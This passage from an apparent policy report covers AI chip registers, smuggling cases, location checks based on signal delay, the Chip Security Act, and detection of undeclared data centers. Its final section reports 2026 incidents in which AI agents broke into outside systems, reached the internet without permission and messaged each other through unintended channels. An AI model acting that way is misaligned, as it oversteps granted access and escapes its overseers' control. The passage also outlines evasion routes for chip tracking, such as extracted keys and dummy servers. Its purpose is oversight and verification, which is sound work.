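Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the totals are probably in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch usually uses to add up AI hardware. If so, the untraced 4.5 million would amount to only about 1.8 million processors of the GB200 type, or to more than 4.5 million of a type slower than the H100. A register needs the physical count because each processor has its own serial number.

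The remainder can include chips owned by small cloud companies that publish little about their hardware but have nothing to hide, so it should not be read as a hidden stockpile. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of it too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose, because to reach it a cheat would have to gather nearly all the unaccounted-for chips in one place and power them without anyone noticing. A million H100-equivalents would match Stargate Abilene, one of the largest sites in the world.

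The 78% has been traced to owners, but an authority can know that a company owns half a million chips without knowing which buildings they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten put 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in facilities that Epoch had located. Epoch's more recent figure is 46%, which still leaves the location of about half the capacity unknown. The ownership figures are also estimates of company totals, so they could easily miss a few thousand chips that a buyer passed on to somebody else.

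### How records fail

Several smuggling cases, most of them still allegations, involve failures at different points in the chain, the earliest being the order for manufacture. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register that copied the customer's name from the order form would have listed them all under the wrong owner. The evidence emerged in 2024, when TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor.

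Inspections can also miss diverted chips. A Wccftech headline cites an allegation that the server maker Super Micro smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China using fake servers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes allegations that people set up dummy servers and used hair dryers to move labels. An inspector who only checked labels against a list would find every number present. Inspectors can detect this by requiring each chip to sign a new message with its private key, which a dummy cannot do.

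In the third case, the seller, Nvidia, says that it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, in June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays these figures from Bloomberg, which also reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia had disclosed to the US government fell about 50,000 chips short. That many chips would put a site in the "report" tier of the illustrative scheme if they were as fast as H100s, and in the top tier if they were GB200s.

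None of this proves that the chips went to China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But the episode is a good reason to collect data from more than one party. A register based only on Nvidia's data would have had the same shortfall, while customs records from a third country revealed a discrepancy. If those records had included serial numbers, an official could have asked who sold each of the 17,544 processors and where it is now.

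The smuggling cases that authorities and journalists have found do not show how much they have missed. Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant, and it may be right about those cases. A register with random checks would be one of the few ways to estimate how much goes undetected.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip that can prove its identity can also help to prove roughly where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns an answer that authenticates its identity, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

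maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to roughly 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because a cheat might use a radio link that runs at nearly full light speed.

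Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. If it answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in China. A 30-millisecond answer is inconclusive, because the chip could be in China or nearby on a congested network. Smugglers can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but they cannot make it look closer. The method is harder to use near a border. In Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from China, a single millisecond of unexplained delay is enough to make the result inconclusive.

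Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to tell apart two data centers in the same suburb, so a register would still need inspections to confirm which building the chips are in.

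The scheme depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could put it in a small device near the landmark server and have that device answer while the real chip worked elsewhere. A smuggler can also keep a chip disconnected from outside networks, so that it reports no location. An authority can spot the missing response only if it has a list of chips that should respond, which is presumably why *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining delay checks with a central chip registry. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

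Companies already use parts of this technology. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to send operating data to Nvidia's cloud service. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, about as many as the first cluster at Colossus 2 alone.

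It is hard to judge how well Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool would catch smugglers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. Nvidia also plans to visit customer sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse to comply.

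Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they do with it. For example, a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia that never leave their approved address, and only identity checks on cloud customers would reveal who is renting them.

### The Chip Security Act

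The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the last congressional leader whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

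The most detailed recent text is an amendment from June 2026. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources described the later changes as minimal. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms and vary them by country and company:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or another entity that the department considers reliable;
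- location checks by signal delay, using software or firmware;
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The amendment would not direct the department to require hardware changes, kill switches or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area). The timetable is slow compared with how fast the clusters are growing.

| Time after enactment | Step | Date if enacted in late December 2026 |
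|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rules, and a mechanism for every covered export | December 2027 |
| 2 years | First annual assessment of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to 4 years | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

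Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms, and that audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the date of an inspection can move chips back before it, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Both points seem right, and Commerce could fix both problems through its own rules without returning to Congress.

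Under the provision closest to a true register, Commerce "may" keep a record of the location and current end-user of each exported chip, but does not have to. It may also require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. The March version that Rehman quotes requires Commerce to make companies report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but the June version only allows Commerce to do so. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require only ten more full-time officials, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

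#### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Former congressional staff, however, told Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia had said tracking would take entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool.

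Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available, and the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence also makes it hard to call the technology "infeasible".

"Untested" is a fairer description of location technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that it is brittle, unproven at scale and easy to deceive when the chip reports its own position. A demonstration on a few cooperative servers is weak evidence that the technology would work on a million chips, some of them owned by a well-funded smuggler. However, the trade associations want proof at global scale before any requirement applies, and as the Center for AI Safety replies, nobody can produce that proof without deploying the system. Commerce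 could resolve this by starting with one region and publishing the rate of failed checks.

China objects for different reasons. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking functions. More recently its foreign ministry accused Washington of using the Megaspeed affair as a pretext for a blockade, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. Whether or not the security complaint has merit, a register run by the United States would let it see where other countries keep their chips without giving them any information in return. A rival state would be more likely to accept a shared register that covered both sides.

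The bill's requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, which has all five of the largest sites in Epoch's November ranking. An authority would therefore need a separate law to learn where the chips in Colossus 2 came from and where they go when SpaceXAI replaces them.

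## Finding large data centers that nobody has declared

Chip registers and lists of declared facilities include only what somebody has reported, so an authority also has to search for unreported chips and facilities. Baker and colleagues point out that an undeclared cluster may occupy part of a data center the authority already knows about, where inspectors can look for it, or it may have its own building. To find an unknown building, analysts have to rely mostly on evidence gathered from outside the site.

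Investigators looking for undeclared data centers usually start with public records, which are cheap and cover many sites. Once they have a shortlist, they move on to slower and more intrusive sources.

### Permits and company filings

In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. The application lists each generator's capacity. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, so their total capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than peak demand. Applications for gas turbines tend to contain more detail, sometimes including blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Tax agreements and company reports can provide some of the missing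 information.

Local governments hold most of these documents. Many in the United States publish them online, but practice varies there and even more between countries. A domestic regulator could order local offices to forward every application for a large project, whereas a foreign analyst has to rely on what is public.

False alarms arise mainly because permits describe plans. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so for a time the permits covered more than was being built. Permits also give little information about what the computers will do. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that non-AI work used more than 80% of data center electricity.

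### Grid connections and electricity records

Before a large site can draw power from the grid, its operator has to request a connection. Epoch has used announcements of new demand from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, to learn about planned data centers. Once a site is running, the utility's meter records how much power it uses and when. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for a high, continuous load that barely changes between day and night.

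Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using the energy that reaches a site to roughly estimate the computation done there. They compare this to economists checking China's reported growth against its energy use, and caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

Many other customers, such as smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cold stores and telephone exchanges, also have a flat load because they run around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, since they too are halls full of processors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts (MW), including sites of up to 500 MW. A utility can easily see a 10 MW customer, but it can't tell from the meter alone whether that customer is training a model.

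Utilities own this data, so a domestic regulator can demand it, but a rival government generally can't. Grid records also leave out electricity that a site generates for itself, as Colossus 2 openly did with gas turbines in its early months. In the United States, turbines need an air-quality permit, so an analyst with both grid and permit records may still find the site.

### Satellite images

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in a row along the side. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, although Chinese substations are often inside buildings, so only the cables are visible.

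Analysts can get these images without permission from the country being photographed. The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides free, frequent images sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count fans, an analyst has to buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Epoch used both levels of detail after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers looked for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

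Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows what the same approach can establish in China. Epoch judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and some of its cooling fans appeared as coloured smears in satellite images, a sign that they were moving. In March 2026, vapour was visible above that building's cooling towers. Another building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it as fully operational until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. One of the site's three zones lacks the cooling that AI work would require, though a simple count of data center buildings would have included it.

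Epoch's estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents for the Horinger buildings assumes that about 76% of their capacity is in use, which is the reported share for racks in the area. Satellite images cannot verify that figure. If the racks were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000, enough to move the site into the top tier of the illustrative scheme.

Nearly all the electricity that chips consume becomes heat, so Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a site has started operating, but only for sites it has already found, and drones need access to the airspace. Heat also doesn't distinguish a data center from other busy facilities, such as smelters.

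Analysts can also overlook a large AI data center in satellite images. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as racks use more power.

### From cooling fans to a number of chips

Epoch has turned these observations into a public method for estimating a site's size. It took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst counts the units in an image and applies two formulas:

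IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling. For companies such as Google, Epoch assumes that a facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power, and the cooling capacity should lie between IT power and peak facility power. The computers in this building could therefore draw about 175 to 210 MW.

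Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure. Where Epoch had reference values, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of them, but it tuned the model on the same data, so errors at an unfamiliar site may well be larger. Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. At the Wisconsin Fairwater site, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which it recognised as unrealistic.

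Suppose an analyst finds a 100 MW site and allows 1 to 1.5 kilowatts (kW) for each H100, including its share of the site's other power use. The site could then power roughly 67,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The number of H100s that a 100 MW data center could hold depends on whether the 100 MW is IT power, power for the whole site, or average use. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each, which is close to the rating of the servers alone. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, bringing the total to about 1.4 kW. Cooling and other facility loads raise it to between 1.6 and 1.9 kW. So 100 MW of IT power would support about 73,000 H100s, but 100 MW for the whole site would support only 52,000 to 61,000, which is below the simple range. Capacity estimates based on electricity bills need to be adjusted upward, because bills reflect average use. If average use is 60–80%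 of capacity, a site that averages 100 MW was built for 125 to 167 MW.

Newer chips change the answer more than any of these factors. A GB200 processor uses up to about 1.2 kW, and Epoch multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the network. The same 100 MW of IT power then supports only 48,000 processors, but they do the work of 121,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the Omaha site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW to 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would multiply by 4.5 while power increased by two-thirds.

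| Chips | H100-equivalents per 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C (Horinger, 2026) | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 73,000 |
| Google's mix at Omaha, 2026 | 84,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 121,000 |
| Google's projected mix at Omaha, 2028 | 229,000 |

When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. This works for Google or Microsoft, but not for an undeclared site whose owner is unknown. A 100 MW site in China could hold 48,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were Huawei's, or two and a half times as many if they were smuggled GB200s. Without chip records or an informant to narrow it down, an estimate for such a site should be a range at least that wide.

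### How much the public catalogue covers

The 15% coverage that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 was soon out of date. By mid-September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites in its catalogue held 44% of global AI computing capacity, close to its December figure of 46%. The July figure may not measure quite the same thing, but the rise suggests that many of the missing sites were detectable and nobody had looked for them yet.

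The catalogue is weaker evidence about sites that somebody wants to keep secret, because Epoch AI usually starts with a lead from the news, a company announcement or another database. Epoch mostly prioritizes the largest sites and, with some exceptions, includes only those that began operating in 2024 or later. A recent edition lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 159 MW each. Epoch warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

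### Customs and financial records

Trade and bank records track chip purchases rather than buildings. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in a region's chip imports far beyond what its declared facilities need. Both countries' customs services hold such data, so the exporting country has a record even if the importing country won't share its own. The Malaysian records in the Megaspeed case show how useful such data can be. One precedent is the US government's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers of American defence exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

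Banks could similarly flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. They already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Wasil and colleagues describe one such report from the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. At the 2025 price used earlier, 5,000 H100s would cost about $160 million. A bank would notice a payment that large, but orders of that size are ordinary for a cloud company.

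False alarms come mainly from distributors that import chips to resell and cloud companies that stock up before a new hall opens. Customs records are also better evidence that chips exist than of where they are, because the delivery address may be a warehouse. They omit chips that a country makes and uses at home, which is a serious gap for China.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Anyone who helps build, wire or run a data center might report it. Wasil and colleagues include contractors and local residents among potential whistleblowers, and recommend secure reporting channels, legal protection and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

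An undeclared site is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those people has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one comes forward is 63% if 200 people know and 10% if 20 do. In practice, people don't decide independently, because fear of punishment affects all of them at once. Also, bank employees covered by the securities programme can report their employer to the government, but at a secret state facility the government is the employer. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may not be enough in that case and suggest regular interviews in person.

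Tips also produce false alarms. A reward leads some people to report guesses or to report others out of spite, and a resident who reports a noisy building full of fans may have found a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI data center.

Baker and colleagues rank human sources above images. They treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence activities as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal any kind of violation, and they classify satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. This ranking makes sense because they are concerned with a state determined to hide what it is doing. A domestic regulator looking for companies that failed to register would probably learn more from permits and satellite images.

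They also acknowledge that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can combine informants, intercepted communications and access to computer systems without the other state's consent, but outsiders struggle to verify the agencies' conclusions and cannot judge their success rate from public information.

Some kinds of technical intelligence are of limited help in finding undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, while its traffic with the outside world is modest and intermittent. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can help confirm suspicions about a particular site but are impractical for searching a whole country.

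### How small a site can analysts find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detection changes with size. The table follows their analysis for a facility that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Prospect of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
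| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign in images or power use |

The change comes at around 10 MW because cooling towers and large chiller plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small.

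There is less direct evidence, and it all comes from one image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show where in that range the classifier starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

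Detection is harder if a state is actively hiding its facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it had the chips. Such a cluster would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. The two judgements are compatible, since 5,000 H100s fall just below the 10 MW line even without any attempt to hide them.

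A state that spread a training run over 20 such clusters would also give analysts 20 chances to find one. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery and the chances were independent, the probability of finding at least one would be 88%. The chances may not be independent, however, because 20 sites of the same design are likely to share the same strengths.

Because of these limits, any rule that depends on finding sites from outside could miss some of them. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s can perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The "register" tier of the illustrative scheme, which covers 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, is almost entirely below the size that satellites can reliably find. An authority could enforce that tier only through chip records, informants and owners' declarations.

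The gap will also grow as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips each year do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. If the smallest reliably visible site stays at 10 MW and now holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site of that size will hold about 26,000 in two years.

### Combining weak methods

When undeclared clusters are rare, even a fairly accurate screening method can flag far more ordinary buildings than clusters. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings worth considering, 20 of which contain undeclared clusters. Satellite screening that catches 90% of the clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce 18 real sites and about 1,000 false alarms. An analyst could then check the flagged buildings against power records. If that check also catches 90% of the clusters but wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings,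 about 16 real sites and 50 false alarms remain, few enough for a small team to investigate one at a time.

This approach would miss two more sites. An analyst could instead investigate every building that either method flagged and expect to catch nearly all 20 sites, but that would mean visiting about 6,000 buildings. The first approach suits an authority with few inspectors, while the second makes sense only if missing a single site would be a disaster and someone will pay for the visits.

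This arithmetic assumes that the methods fail for unrelated reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is reasonable for sites of the same size, but when sizes differ, both methods fail on the same sites, because a small cluster has little cooling equipment and a small electricity bill.

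Shared failures can remove most of the benefit of adding methods. Three methods that each miss 40% of undeclared sites would together miss only 6% if their errors were independent. But if 30% of the sites are too small for any of the methods to detect, and each method independently misses one in seven of the rest, each still misses 40% on its own, and together they miss 30%. The individual success rates are the same in both cases, so an authority can't tell the cases apart without testing the methods on the same set of known sites.

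Sources can also fail together for reasons other than size. If one government runs the utilities, the customs service and the permit offices, a single decision can make all three sets of records unavailable or wrong. Sources may also repeat each other, as when a news story and a permit both rely on the company's own plan. Epoch had six estimates of the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147. Their agreement is convincing mainly because some were based on cooling equipment and chip counts, not just on company statements.

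An authority that already searches satellite images should add a source that fails for different reasons. A second satellite company would help with cloudy days but not with small buildings. Informants would help more, although a small site also has fewer people who could report it. Chip records depend least on the size of the building, so they are probably the best complement to satellite images.

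## Judging whether a known facility is poorly monitored

After finding a site and estimating its capacity, an authority still has to decide whether the existing oversight is good enough. No law or technical standard appears to define a poorly monitored data center. A workable definition would cover any site above the relevant threshold where an outside authority could not establish who uses the chips, for what purpose, and under which safety conditions.

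The closest guidance comes from lawyers who advise on US export controls. An advisory on Mondaq urges companies that host other people's servers to know which AI chips they hold, who owns and accesses them, and for what purposes. That covers much of the definition, but because the advice is meant to protect hosts from penalties, it doesn't address whether an outsider could check their answers or whether anyone could stop a dangerous training run.

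### A test with eight questions

The test below draws on verification proposals, export-control advice and the security failures of 2026, and no authority has adopted it. An answer counts only if someone independent of the operator has seen the evidence in the third column.

| Topic | Question | Evidence that would settle it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Has the owner declared itself and the site's location? | A declaration that matches land, permit and utility records | The name of a holding company |
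| Inventory | Do the chips match the declared list? | A random sample of chips that prove their identity | Serial numbers on labels |
| Tenants | Does the authority know who ends up using the chips? | Names down to the developer of each large run | The name of the first reseller |
| Records | Does the operator log large workloads where nobody can quietly change the entries? | Copies in storage that neither the operator nor the workload can rewrite | A log file on the cluster itself |
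| Outside checks | Can an outsider check those records? | An inspector who chooses the dates and the runs | A summary by the operator |
| Security | Does the operator control network access and protect model weights? | A recent attempt by outside testers to get in and out | A network diagram |
| Incidents | Does the operator report incidents promptly? | Past reports, dated from the event | A statement after the press has the story |
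| Stopping | Can someone stop a run? | A timed drill | A written procedure |

An operator can make records hard to alter by giving each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The operator sends the latest fingerprint to the authority every day. If someone later edits an old entry, the fingerprints from that entry onward change and no longer match the authority's copies. This method can't detect an entry that was false when written.

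A facility is poorly monitored if the authority cannot tell who uses its chips, what they use them for, or under which safety conditions. The authority needs to know the tenants to establish the first, sound records and outside checks to establish the second, and evidence about security and whether training can be stopped to establish the third. A failed inventory is usually enough to call a facility poorly monitored too, because anyone could be using the chips missing from the list. Slow incident reporting alone is not enough, though it should be corrected, because the authority could still find the incident in the records.

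### Foreign and secret sites can pass

Whether a facility is poorly monitored depends on what a particular authority can find out about it, so the same site may be well monitored by one government and poorly monitored by another. A data center in Malaysia counts as well monitored if its operator names every tenant and lets inspectors choose which records to read. A military cluster can also count as well monitored, even if its address is classified, provided that inspectors with security clearance can visit it and read its logs.

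Being publicly known doesn't make a facility much better monitored. Anyone can look up who owns Colossus 2 and roughly how big it is, but public information doesn't show which training runs took place there last month or how quickly someone could have stopped one.

### Overseas sites rented through intermediaries

Suppose a property company in Malaysia hosts servers that belong to a leasing firm. The leasing firm rents them to a cloud reseller, which rents them to the subsidiary of an AI developer. Each company has a contract with the next and may know nothing about the others. If an inspector asks the property company who its customer is, it will truthfully name the leasing firm, and the inspector still won't know who uses the servers.

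According to Mondaq, it may no longer be safe for hosts to assume that export controls are only their tenants' concern. Even a host outside the United States can be liable if restricted chips or sanctioned users turn up in its building through a sub-tenant. Most violations don't require intent, though intent increases the penalty. This liability gives a host some reason to ask who the end user is, but a tenant several contracts away has no obvious reason to answer.

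The allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, concern two of the eight questions. The reported gap of about 50,000 chips concerns the inventory question, and the suspicion that Chinese users benefited partly concerns the tenant question. Nobody has proved the allegations in court, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. An authority applying the test would record both answers as missing, which means it lacks the information and doesn't imply that Megaspeed is guilty.

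Whether a Chinese company should be allowed to rent American chips abroad is a separate question. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November 2026 that the White House had added provisions against such access to the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip exports, and that Nvidia was lobbying against such curbs. A site whose Chinese tenant is fully identified passes the tenant test whether or not the rental is allowed. If Congress banned the rental, the site would be openly breaking the law, and some tenants would probably add another intermediary.

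### Government and military clusters

At a state-run cluster, the operator and the authority overseeing it may both answer to the same minister. Even if the records are excellent and the guards are armed, nobody independent can then say what the chips are being used for. A domestic civilian regulator could fill this gap if the law gave it inspectors with security clearances. A rival state would need an agreement. Without one, it would have to mark most of the eight answers as missing.

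The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Reporting requirements for companies would not cover a cluster run by a defence ministry unless each government chose to include its own sites.

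Public ownership doesn't guarantee good containment either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations, the institute found that this may have happened partly because nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access. A test environment is far smaller than a training cluster, but it needs the same kind of instructions and controls.

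### Smaller cloud providers

A small provider may own 5,000 chips and have a few staff who handle contracts, security, regulators and everything else. It can measure a customer's electricity use and data traffic, and it knows who pays the bill. But it often can't see what the customer is computing, and customers with valuable models will want to keep that private.

Nvidia's planned tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies should help establish which chips a provider has. But a provider with a complete and accurate chip list could still be poorly monitored if it doesn't vet its tenants, keep adequate records and undergo outside checks.

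A developer that splits its chip rentals among several small providers can also sign each contract through a different subsidiary. To count all the chips the developer rents, an authority would need every provider's customer list and the subsidiaries' ownership records.

### Four incidents at leading laboratories

In 2026, the companies with the best-documented chips had serious trouble with the environments where they train and test models. In each case, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take a series of actions by itself) went beyond the systems its developer meant it to use.

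| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic's Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | The organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
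| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | The Australian government on 10 September |
| An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring, about 15 minutes later | The public by 26 September |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, announced a break-in four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signals. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through an unintended channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test. Responders traced the cause, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, staff took a compromised system offline after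 another alert, and the tests resumed two days later.

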